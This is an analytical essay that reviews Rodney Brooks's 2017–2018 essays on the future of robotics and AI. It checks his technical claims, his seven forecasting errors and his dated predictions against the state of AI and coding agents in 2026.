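# Rodney Brooks's "Future of Robotics and AI" essays, 2017–2018: their claims and how they fared

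## The eight essays and Brooks's history of AI

Between August 2017 and July 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published eight essays on his blog under the label [FoR&AI], short for "Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence". Brooks thinks people can probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general competence of a person, but that it will take a century or more. The essays explain why many others expected it sooner. They also retell the history of AI, describe how its main methods work and list what machines could not yet do, often in enough detail to check against the machines of late 2026.

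By 2017 Brooks had been in the field for forty years. He joined the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1977, where he wrote a PhD thesis on computer vision, and was a new professor at MIT by late 1984. The next year he wrote the paper that introduced the subsumption architecture, a way of controlling a robot with layers of simple reactions and no central plan. Brooks recalls in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018) that both reviewers advised the journal to reject it, but the editor published it anyway. He later directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and cofounded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, according to the author's note under his *Discover* article *The Robot Invasion Is Coming*. At the time of the essays, his company Rethink Robotics was selling robots to factories. He was still adding to his blog in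 August 2026, and it links to a later company, Robust.AI.

Two of the essays came out on August 28, 2017. *Machine Learning Explained* shows how a program learns by way of a toy example, and *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* starts from the earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan in March 2011. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* followed on September 7, 2017, and *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* on April 26, 2018 (the blog dates the post a day later). The remaining four, all from July 15, 2018, are parts of one long essay called *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, a nod to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Each part supplies one list:

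- Part I: four past approaches to AI, which are symbolic AI, neural networks, traditional robotics and behavior-based robotics.
- Part II, *Beyond the Turing Test*: two tests of general intelligence, a robot that cares for an old man at home (ECW) and a program that plans the first dialysis ward ever built (SLP).
- Part III, *Hard Things Today*: seven things machines did badly, namely perceiving, handling objects, reading a book, diagnosing and repairing faults, relating behavior to maps, writing or debugging a program, and bonding with people.
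- Part IV, *Things to Work on Now*: four goals, which are the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

In Part I, Brooks calls *Steps* the penultimate essay of the series and promises a last one later in 2018, which would return to the philosophical assumptions behind his early robot work. In August 2025, his index of the series still ended with the four parts from July 2018.

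### Four approaches

Brooks dates symbolic AI to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, for which the computer scientist John McCarthy had coined the name "artificial intelligence". A symbolic program stores statements and draws conclusions from them. For example, it can conclude that Fluffy is a mammal from the statements that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat. Brooks then replaces "cat" with "g0537", "mammal" with "g0083" and "Fluffy" with "g2536", and the program concludes that g2536 is a g0083. It runs exactly as before because it only checks whether symbols are the same, and the English words are there only for the programmer.

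The remaining problem is grounding, which means connecting a symbol inside the program to the thing in the world it stands for. Brooks says that in most working systems, people made this connection. With a search engine, for example, a person chooses the search terms, reads the summaries and decides which page is right. Brooks compares a program without such help to someone trying to learn Korean from a dictionary whose definitions are all in Korean. A human reader might guess a few words from knowing the human world the dictionary describes, but a visitor from another planet would have no such knowledge to start from.

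Traditional robotics, which Brooks traces to work at Stanford in 1968, tried to connect the symbols to the physical world with cameras and arms. Early robots operated in carefully lit rooms full of painted blocks. The Cart, which Hans Moravec ran outdoors at Stanford in 1979, needed about fifteen minutes to travel one meter, and moving shadows confused it. Brooks says that forty years of AI research had done almost nothing for factory robots, which followed detailed scripts.

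Map building was the great exception. A robot that drives around slightly misjudges each distance and turn, and the errors accumulate until its map is useless. In 1985 Raja Chatila in Toulouse and Brooks at MIT independently published the same remedy. When the robot recognizes a landmark it has passed before, its path has closed a loop, and it can go back through its observations since then and reduce all the errors together. Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard gave this a better statistical basis by 1991, and the method, now called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), went into self-driving cars and drones. Along the way researchers dropped the symbols and kept only geometry and probabilities.

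By then Brooks himself had given up on central models of the world. His programs devoted their computation to estimating their own possible errors, while insects moved around perfectly well with very few neurons. He reasoned that evolution must have begun with direct links from sensing to action. In behavior-based robotics, many such links run in parallel, each responding to a small part of the sensor data, and a rule of thumb settles conflicts when two links call for different movements. The robot needs no internal model because it can always react to the world directly. His example from 2018 is MIT's Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot that climbed stairs blind, correcting each leg as soon as something went wrong. He credits the approach with more than 20 million robots in people's homes. He also admits to "perhaps lacking a little humility" in including his own invention among the four.

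Neural networks have the most broken history. By Brooks's count researchers took them up and dropped them three times before the revival of 2006 that led to deep learning, which means networks of many layers. The basic unit, an artificial neuron, takes in numbers x1 to xn, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results: w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn. That sum can be any size, so a second step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

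f(x) = 1/(1 + e^-x)

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. An engineer labels the neurons in the last layer, so that one should output a value near 1 when the picture shows a cat and another should do so when it shows a car.

To train the network, the engineer shows it a picture whose content is known, compares the output with the right answer and changes each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. This calculation uses the slope of the sigmoid, which is easy to get from the output alone as f(x)·(1 − f(x)). The slope is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and about 0.1 when the output is 0.88. Back propagation, a technique from the 1980s, carries the error backward from the last layer to the earlier ones, so that a single error can be used to adjust weights in every layer. Brooks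 describes networks of that decade as two or three layers deep and the new ones as about twelve. The second figure was already out of date, and a reader pointed out under the *Origins* essay that companies routinely ran networks of around a hundred layers.

Part I ends by marking each approach from one to three on six criteria. Symbolic AI does best at composition, since one part of a program can pass its symbols to another. Neural networks do best at getting symbols out of raw perception, traditional robotics at spatial relations, and behavior-based robotics at existing continuously in a changing world, which Brooks regards as the closest AI had come to sentience. The other two criteria are ambiguity and cognition. Each approach totals eight or nine points, and a human child gets six hundred. The child's score is a joke with a serious point, since the maximum possible total is eighteen.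 Brooks assigned all the marks by his own judgement, without running any tests, and he calls those for cognition "a little subjective".

### Learning with matchboxes

Brooks's fullest account of what "learning" means in a machine uses the example of a program Donald Michie built without a computer. Around 1960 Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had become a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh, could not get time on a computer, so he built his learning program out of matchboxes. Michie (1963) described it in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* as a trial-and-error device that learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe).

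Each box stands for one position in which it is the machine's turn and holds colored beads, with one color for each possible move. An operator finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead without looking, and plays the square that its color stands for. If the machine loses, the operator throws away the beads drawn during that game. Otherwise, the operator returns each bead to its box, adding one more of the same color after a tie or three more after a win. The machine learns only through these changes, which make moves that have led to wins more likely.

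Brooks counts 304 boxes (Michie had 287) and 1,087 adjustable bead counts. He simulated the machine and trained it for 4,000 games at a time. Against a perfect opponent, it learned to draw every game, usually within about 200 games. But when Brooks then set it against a player that made a quarter of its moves at random, it won only 38% of the games, compared with 56% when it had trained against that player from the start.

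He compares this with how a child learns. A child can be told to complete three in a row if possible, and otherwise to block the opponent's. A simulated player that follows those two rules and moves at random the rest of the time beats a fully random player in 86% of games. The matchboxes took 4,000 games to reach that level. Nothing in the matchboxes represents a row, so training one box to finish a diagonal doesn't change the others. Michie had even worked out by hand which positions were rotations or reflections of each other.

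In Brooks's view, engineers in 2017 still fixed the structure of a machine learning program, and training adjusted its numbers. He calls "learning" a "suitcase word", Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many meanings. He says people who hear that a program has learned something credit it with what a person would have learned. In June 2017 he visited DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, and asked how AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, would have performed if the organizers had enlarged the board from 19 by 19 to 29 by 29 on the day of the match. His hosts laughed and said it would have failed even on an 18 by 18 board.

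The matchboxes still describe training well. Engineers still fix a network's structure before training, and training still moves numbers up and down, though there are now billions of them. Brooks's conclusion that a fixed structure blocks generalization looks weaker now. A current chatbot can take the rules of an unfamiliar game from a user's message and try to play by them without any change to its weights. The rules come in as text, which Brooks thought neural networks could not take in.

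### Feeding the output back in

In his comparison of the four approaches, Brooks writes that a neural network's symbols appear only as outputs and that "there is no way to feed them back in". None of his technical claims became outdated faster, because a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind today's chatbots and coding agents, generates text by taking its own output symbols back in as input.

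A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) sets this out for words, multiplying the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the design, states that the model generates each symbol by "consuming the previously generated symbols as additional input". *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, a theory paper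 from September 2026, still takes token-by-token generation as its standard case.

Brooks's example of deep learning at its most impressive is a Google program that in November 2014 captioned a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". He argues that people mistook this performance for general competence, and adds that the network "can only output words, not take them in". That claim was wrong even before transformers existed. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) very probably describes the same program. Its network takes each word it picks as input for picking the next, and continues until it produces a stop signal.

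The error is partly one of scope. Brooks had said he would explain only networks that sort their inputs into labelled classes, and such a network does not take the label "cat" back in as input. His mistake was to extend this to neural networks in general. Part III even discusses Google Translate, which by then used deep learning and took words as input.

The mistake was serious because composition was the one strength he credited only to symbolic AI. A network that can take its own output as input can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, and one model's answer can become another model's prompt. The software agents of 2026 depend on this process.

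The evidence was already public, though not yet famous. The transformer paper appeared in June 2017, two months before the first of the essays. OpenAI released its first GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next word, in June 2018, a month before *Steps*. None of the four parts of *Steps* mentions either one. Brooks did hedge, writing that his prescriptions might soon turn out wrong, and that whatever dated them would be something "not yet known by most researchers" and certainly not a hot topic of the day. The first part of that hedge holds up fairly well, since few people in July 2018 expected next-word prediction to lead very far. But he was wrong to rule out the hot topics, because the work that overtook his prescriptions came out of deep learning, then the hottest topic in the field.

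### Whom Brooks surveyed

*Origins* has a similar gap. It argues that because some groups now called their subject "AGI", journalists wrongly supposed that a serious push for human-level AI had just begun, when most AI researchers had wanted human-level AI since the 1950s. To show how little work had been done under the new name, Brooks reviewed the papers of the people using it. The field's journal had printed 47 papers in ten years, and its annual conference took about twenty a year. He found that none of the papers came close to engineering.

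He then looked at two groups that the press liked to cite. One is an unnamed institute in the eastern San Francisco Bay Area that works on the mathematics of making AGI safe, which fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Its website listed 93 outputs since 2001: 10 journal papers, 29 conference presentations, 9 book chapters and 45 internal reports. Brooks classed 36 of them, including all 10 journal papers, as forecasts of when AGI would arrive, and the other 57 as theory that nobody had put to use. He thought the total was about what one middling professor with students would produce. The other group is a company in Eastern Europe that was funded by one entrepreneur and promised AGI within ten years. It planned to build a universal algorithm that would learn everything from its surroundings and a teacher, an idea Alan Turing had already suggested in 1948.

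The count is a reasonable answer to journalists who thought these two were the leading edge. But as a survey of who was trying to build AGI, it missed the most important groups, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also used the term for his research, and OpenAI said on its website that its mission was to build safe AGI. Brooks examined neither company, though he had visited DeepMind ten months earlier. DeepMind had already built AlphaGo, and OpenAI was two months from releasing GPT.

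## Why Brooks thought AI forecasts go wrong, and the dates he set himself

While Brooks was writing *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* in September 2017, a news site reported that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. According to the site, the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from one million to 50,000. Brooks said that no robots were doing that work yet. The essay describes seven habits of thought that he believed led to such forecasts.

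Brooks had four kinds of forecast in mind. Some people expected AGI soon, and others expected the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. A third group feared very capable machines whose goals conflict with ours, and a fourth feared machines that hate us. Brooks thought AGI was possible in principle but very far off, and he had less and less patience with the other three forecasts.

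### Seven errors

Brooks begins with Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, first used them in combat in 1991 and nearly cancelled the program several times. By 2017 GPS was helping to synchronize the American power grid and determine which seeds farmers planted where. Brooks expected AI to follow the same pattern. But Amara's law gives no dates, so it can't be used to determine whether 2017 was still the short run.

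The second error is imagining magic. Brooks pictures Isaac Newton watching an iPhone light up a chapel, play music and do arithmetic. Newton can't know that it needs recharging or that it can't turn lead into gold. Brooks says people who imagine AI far in the future are equally ignorant of its limits, and when he doubts them, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. Brooks is right that nobody can refute that, but not knowing a machine's limits is also a poor reason to be sure what it will never do. He partly admits this when he quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who said that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong".

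The third error, confusing performance with competence, is discussed below. The fourth is the use of suitcase words, such as "learn" in the matchbox machine example above. Brooks lists 22 such verbs, from "anticipate" to "write", and says that each means far less when applied to a machine than to a person. That gap has since narrowed a great deal for "write" and "explain".

His fifth target is "exponentialism", the belief that whatever has been doubling will go on doubling. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year between 2003 and 2007, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have made it about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Customers stopped paying for more once the device could hold a whole music collection. Other exponentials hit a physical limit, and some apparent ones were never exponential. Brooks put AI in that last group, because deep learning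 had taken thirty years to succeed and he saw its success as "an isolated event". This is probably the weakest of the seven arguments now. Researchers later found that language models improve quite regularly as developers add data, parameters and computing power, a trend that forecasters could extrapolate.

The sixth error is the Hollywood scenario, in which one thing changes and everything else stays the same. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper, and in *Blade Runner*, the hero calls a nearly human robot from a pay phone. Brooks says machines would develop gradually, with grumpy ones and then belligerent ones arriving before any murderous superintelligence, and people would adapt along the way. Whether people could adapt depends on how quickly each generation of machines follows the last, which is disputed. If each generation lasts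 twenty years, people have time to learn from it, but a few months may not be enough.

Brooks also briefly dismisses the best-known story about misaligned goals, in which a machine built to make paper clips turns all available matter into paper clips. He replies that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Most people who worry about such a machine would agree, but they worry that its goal would give it no reason to stop.

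The last error is expecting quick deployment, a subject Brooks knew from decades of selling robots. The B-52H bomber entered service in 1961, and the Air Force expected to fly it until at least 2040. New factories still used a type of controller from 1968 that imitates electrical relays, and Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain them on the day he wrote. A German research van had driven itself along a freeway at 90 kilometers an hour in 1987, and Brooks thought real deployment of self-driving cars might come four, five or six decades later, between 2027 and 2047. His argument has held up well for machines people have to manufacture, but much less well for chatbots, which reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years because those people already owned phones and computers.

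Apart from half of Amara's law, the list covers only errors that make forecasts too early. Brooks also says he can always find two, three or four of these errors in a pundit's argument, so the list isn't much help in telling bad forecasts from good ones.

### Performance and competence

Brooks has returned most often to the third error, which is judging a machine's general ability from one small performance. People constantly judge strangers this way. If someone on a foreign street gives you sensible directions in your language, you might also ask them how to pay for the bus. When a hardware store clerk sends you to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, you ask someone else next time. This works with people because their abilities tend to go together, but Brooks argues that a machine's may not.

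His example is a photo of people playing Frisbee, like the one Google's program captioned in 2014. A person who can say what is happening in the picture can also answer six questions:

- What shape is a Frisbee?
- Roughly how far can a person throw one?
- Can a person eat one?
- Roughly how many people play at once?
- Can a three-month-old baby play?
- Is today's weather suitable?

Brooks correctly wrote that the image-labelling systems of 2017 had "no chance" with these questions, since they could only label more images. A current chatbot can describe the photo, answer the first five questions directly, and look up a forecast for the sixth.

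Brooks (2023) later applied the distinction to LLMs in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, one of the yearly reviews of his own predictions, published a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He described two camps on social media, one posting brilliant answers and the other posting stupid ones, both cherry-picked. He said the trouble for users is not knowing in advance which kind they will get. He applied the distinction again in July 2024, in his "Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence".

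In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that an LLM has learned which word is likely to come next, so it produces something that sounds like an answer but may not be accurate. When he first used ChatGPT, while adapting an old compiler to Apple's M1 chips, it gave him detailed instructions with function names that looked just like Apple's, but the functions did not exist. The anecdote is good evidence about reliability, but his explanation is less convincing, because the training task doesn't determine what a network learns from it. Predicting the next word in a text about Frisbees is easier with something that works like knowledge of Frisbees.

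It is now much harder to test whether Brooks's distinction between performance and competence still separates people from machines. In 2017 it implied that a machine would fail on easy questions closely related to the task it had just done, which anyone could check in a minute. In the 2023 version, he claims only that a machine will fail somewhere unexpected. That is still true of LLMs, but whatever a model gets right can be dismissed as mere performance, and Brooks has not said what result would persuade him that a machine was competent. One possible test is to choose the related questions in advance, put them to a model and to people who do the main task equally well, and compare how often each fails. Even without such a test, the distinction is still sound as advice to users, because a programmer who names an obscure function has usually seen it somewhere, and a model may not have.

 

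Brooks had been much harsher on LLMs before ChatGPT. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) endorsed a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-3 to a ouija board and said its ramblings would keep it out of any serious product. He also claimed that researchers had invented the idea in 1956, when they described neural networks that look up a stored response to every possible input. A reader called this absurd, pointing out that training is the hard part and that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being explicitly trained to. The reader had the better argument, since nobody could build a table with an entry for every possible conversation.

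Brooks's view in 2026 is milder. He credits coding assistants with "real progress" in a narrow but important field and says they no longer give programmers the kind of trouble he had with ChatGPT. He attributes such gains to boxing models in, that is, surrounding them with mechanisms that limit or check their output, and thinks more training won't necessarily help. He expects the competition over the ten years to 2036 to be about those mechanisms.

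### A century or more

The seven errors are reasons to distrust early dates. To argue for later ones, Brooks relied on comparisons in the 2018 essays. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them 99 years later, in 2015. Fusion power was still out of reach after more than sixty years of work. Computer scientists had been stuck since 1971 on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He argued that general intelligence was missing at least a hundred pieces, compared with one for flight.

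Brooks chose these cases himself, and other technologies developed faster. Physicists split the atom in 1938 and had a bomb in 1945. Even his strongest example, at 99 years, doesn't clearly imply a century from 2018. If AI began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, 99 years ends in 2055. The hundred missing pieces don't give a date either unless we have some idea of how fast people find them or whether they come one at a time. LLMs, for example, brought translation, question answering and programming together in one technique.

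Brooks was open about how rough his estimates were. In his predictions post of January 2018, he put the field at "less than 1% of the way" to human-level intelligence, then added that he had made the percentage up. His "a century or more" is best read as an experienced engineer's hunch, and it can't be checked for a very long time. In April 2018 he gave journalists a nearer date, warning them not to come back in ten years (2028) asking where AGI was.

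### Predictions with dates

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published 43 predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. In his dates, "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by that year, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together form a window.

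Brooks estimated how soon a technology would arrive by asking how much of it already existed. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he considered it very far off, and if there were only prototypes, still far off. If people already used versions of it at scale and only gradual improvements remained, it might come fairly soon. He considered electric cars easy because most of the car was a century old, and the hyperloop, a proposal to send passengers through tubes at high speed, hard because almost every part was new. When he tried the method on IPv6, an internet addressing standard from 1996, he found that he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010. At the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

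Six of the rows are about AI as a field:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Correct |
| The technical press reports on those limits | BY 2018 | Correct |
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Correct |
| Venture capitalists want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic, since they got there sooner |
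| A generally agreed "next big thing" emerges beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct: LLMs, in 2023 |
| The press and researchers outgrow the Turing test and Asimov's laws of robotics as measures of progress | NET 2022 | Correct |

The first was hardly a forecast, since 2017 was already over and Brooks noted that the grumbling had begun. Brooks marked the third generously. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) thought the press had not quite reached that point. A year later he decided that it had, mainly because of a story in *The Economist* about people starting to understand AI's limitations. That story fits the second row, which predicted stories about limits, but the third predicted stories that the era of deep learning was over. The era was not over, and ChatGPT was still to come. Brooks had told a commenter in 2018 that deep learning techniques were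 here to stay and only the hype would burst.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) considered candidates for the "next big thing" he had predicted, including transformers, and complained that they all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came along, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". In January 2023 he favored neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older symbolic methods. In January 2024 he settled on LLMs and marked the prediction correct.

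By the standard Brooks set himself in 2022, his prediction of something "beyond deep learning" should have received the bad grade. LLMs are deep learning, and he describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. He deserves credit for the timing, which he calls lucky, and for saying that the key papers already existed, as the transformer paper did. The *Los Angeles Times* gave a more favorable account in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), which described him as fighting hype "one successful prediction at a time".

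### How he marks himself

Brooks colors a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and a shade of blue if he was too optimistic. A NET ("no earlier than") date turns green if the event hasn't happened when that year arrives. A forecaster can therefore earn green by choosing dates a few years away for things that nobody is close to doing, so the number of green dates alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

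Comparing Brooks with other forecasters of the time is more telling, and he did very well against the industry leaders whose predictions about driverless cars he had collected in 2017. By January 2022, 17 of the 23 predictions on his list had come due, and he reported that none had come true. He also questioned some of his own green marks. Nobody had built special freeway lanes for driverless cars, or garages where cars park themselves, but nobody had been trying to, so he asked whether he deserved credit. He recolored the freeway prediction to mark it as too optimistic.

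Brooks's BY dates, the years by which he expected something to have happened, are riskier, and his record on them is mixed. SpaceX put people into orbit in 2020, within the time he predicted, but the second company he expected to do so by 2022 did not succeed until 2024.

In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but not in the way companies had promised. His main example is Waymo, whose taxis have no driver on board. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) points out that remote staff can give the cars instructions and that gig workers go out to shut doors left open. Those differences are real, but his 2018 taxi predictions don't mention remote staff, and he ruled them out explicitly only a year later. The category also softens only the results that would otherwise show he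 was too pessimistic.

In the same post, from July 2026, Brooks settles seven predictions early. Six have NET dates of 2027 or 2028, and most look likely to hold. For instance, one concerned when electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales, and their share in 2025 was less than 8.5%. For the prediction about driverless taxis in fifty cities, he loosened the definition to let Waymo count and still thought it couldn't happen by the end of 2027. The seventh prediction was wrong, because space companies will not be flying tourists on weekly suborbital trips by 2026. That leaves 19 predictions open, none due before 2030.

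The date for the first driverless taxi service in a major American city is NET 2022 in the original post and the 2020 and 2021 scorecards, but NET 2021 in the scorecards from 2022 on. Brooks states that he has never altered the column of dates, so this looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect the prediction's score, because no service met his definition at the end of 2021.

### Four speeds

In August 2026, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) turned the last of the seven errors into a general theory. By his account, a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Neural networks took about sixty years to get from the artificial neuron of 1960 to LLMs. Hype can spread within a year. Deployment at scale typically takes twenty years or more, even for software, and reshaping the world economy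 takes over fifty. He says forecasters go wrong when they see one speed and assume the others will match it. He accepts that a breakthrough often starts a "gold rush", with major improvements every six months or so, but he doesn't think deployment moves at that pace.

A reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, and that generative AI might need ten years where the car had needed fifty. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his examples. The historical record supports him on the average case. But people had to develop and deploy all of those technologies by themselves, and an AI that can do part of that work might shorten the first and third of his time scales. Brooks doesn't consider that possibility in his reply.

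## Reading, planning, programming and conversation

Many of the abilities Brooks found missing from AI in 2018, including reading, planning, programming and conversation, don't require a body, so it is fair to test chatbots and software agents on them. Of his views on these abilities, his view of programming is now the most outdated.

### Programming

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks wrote that AI able to read, debug and write code was "not even in the same galaxy", a common view at the time. A Google project began applying machine learning to writing code in 2018, and one of its members recalls in a talk on the conference site Conffab that "nobody would give us a time of day".

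Brooks based part of his case on mathematical limits. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop. Minsky warned in 1967 that some questions about even a very small computer would take longer to answer than the universe will last. But the same limits apply to human programmers, who Brooks says get by on rules of thumb, experiments and simulations in their heads. He thought machines were nowhere near doing that, partly because so much of a program's meaning is in its comments and variable names, which don't affect how it runs.

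To show how much the names matter, he wrote a short routine in the language C that reverses a list. Each item in the list stores the address of the next one, and the routine repeats four steps until it runs out of items:

`temp=(address *)*list, *list=(address)rev, rev=list, list=temp`

The first step saves the address of the next item. The second makes the current item point back to the part already in reverse order, the third makes it the new front of that part, and the fourth moves on. For a list A, B, C, the values after each round are:

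| Round | temp | Changed link | rev | list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | not set | none | empty | A |
| 1 | B | A points to nothing | A | B |
| 2 | C | B points to A | B | C |
| 3 | empty | C points to B | C | empty |

The routine returns C, which now leads to B and then to A. Brooks then replaced every meaningful name with a single letter, much as he had turned Fluffy into g2536:

`e=(a*)*c, *c=(a)d, d=c, c=e`

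He sent this version to two colleagues without telling them what "a" stood for. One sketched data structures, compiled and ran the code, and after many crashes guessed that it was walking down a list. The other saw that "e" only held a value temporarily during a swap, suspected a list reversal and confirmed it on paper. Both found the version with names straightforward.

Brooks's second example came from TextEdit, the Mac's simple text editor. The routine compares two text encodings, which are schemes for storing characters as numbers, to determine which goes first in a sorted list. Brooks read it in isolation, wrote a paragraph about what he could infer and guaranteed that no AI program at the time could do the same. He was surely right about 2018, but his reading contains a mistake. He says twice that encodings with one byte per character come first. The code puts Unicode encodings first,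 as described in the comment above it, and does not check the number of bytes. Given Mac Roman, which uses one byte per character, and UTF-16, a Unicode encoding that uses at least two, it puts UTF-16 first. He also says the routine returns 1 or −1, though it returns 0 when the two encodings are the same.

Programmers now routinely ask coding assistants to explain routines of this length. Neither example tests a current model well, though, because the model may have seen both: list reversal is a textbook exercise, and Apple has published TextEdit's code as a sample for developers. Commercial games are harder, since their makers usually keep the source code private and compiling it discards most of the names and comments. What remains resembles thousands of routines like Brooks's single-letter version. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code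 of such games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. They can check the result automatically against the original, so the model can make many wrong guesses along the way.

As a practical test, Brooks also reasoned that if a system could understand either version of his list routine, it would be in every programmer's editor and productivity would be "through the roof". The prediction about editors has largely come true. GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, in 2021, and by 2025 47% of developers in Stack Overflow's survey were using AI tools daily. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the AI-written share of new code at Google was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. Human developers still review that code.

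The jump in productivity has been hard to establish. In a randomized trial that the research group METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

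That refusal is some evidence, but developers in the first trial had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a model-training script with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and it can't show how either group compares with people working without AI.

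Faster coding also doesn't necessarily speed up a company's software production by the same amount. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output did. After firms introduced agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Brooks's criterion was therefore a poor one, because he inferred from the lack of a productivity boom that no machine could understand code, and machines can now understand code while the boom is still in dispute.

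Brooks also brought up programming because people who feared superintelligence expected it to rewrite its own code and rapidly become smarter. He replied that it would first have to understand the messy code that humans had written. He also argued that a headline about learning software that wrote learning software was exaggerated. People had written a fixed algorithm, and a network only adjusted its settings, such as the number of layers in the networks it built.

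Machines now meet Brooks's condition to a considerable extent, but meeting it is not enough. To build a better model, developers also have to choose data, design experiments and pay for computing power. According to Decrypt's summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress by October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile, and the report's is more useful because it rests on measurements.

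Outsiders can't easily settle the matter at other companies either. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Reading, and a degree from MIT

Brooks thought books were hard for machines to understand because authors leave out whatever they expect their readers to know. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus. If someone sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls the pin out and says "it had a hole", a reader knows that "it" means the carrot. He said common sense narrows the many possible meanings of a sentence to the plausible ones and then to the probable ones.

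In 2018, Google's and Microsoft's translators could already use some context to choose between meanings of a word. They translated "working" into German as "funktioniert" for a telephone and "arbeitet" for an electrician, but they went wrong when the necessary context was several sentences away. Brooks conceded that deep learning picked up some common sense, but argued that a person usually had to interpret the output, so the program couldn't combine one piece of that knowledge with another. A machine would refute him if it could read an unfamiliar text and correctly answer questions whose answers weren't stated there. Chatbots now do that routinely, and they can build one inference on another. They still make mistakes, particularly over long texts, but few readers would now blame a lack of everyday knowledge, which Brooks saw as the problem.

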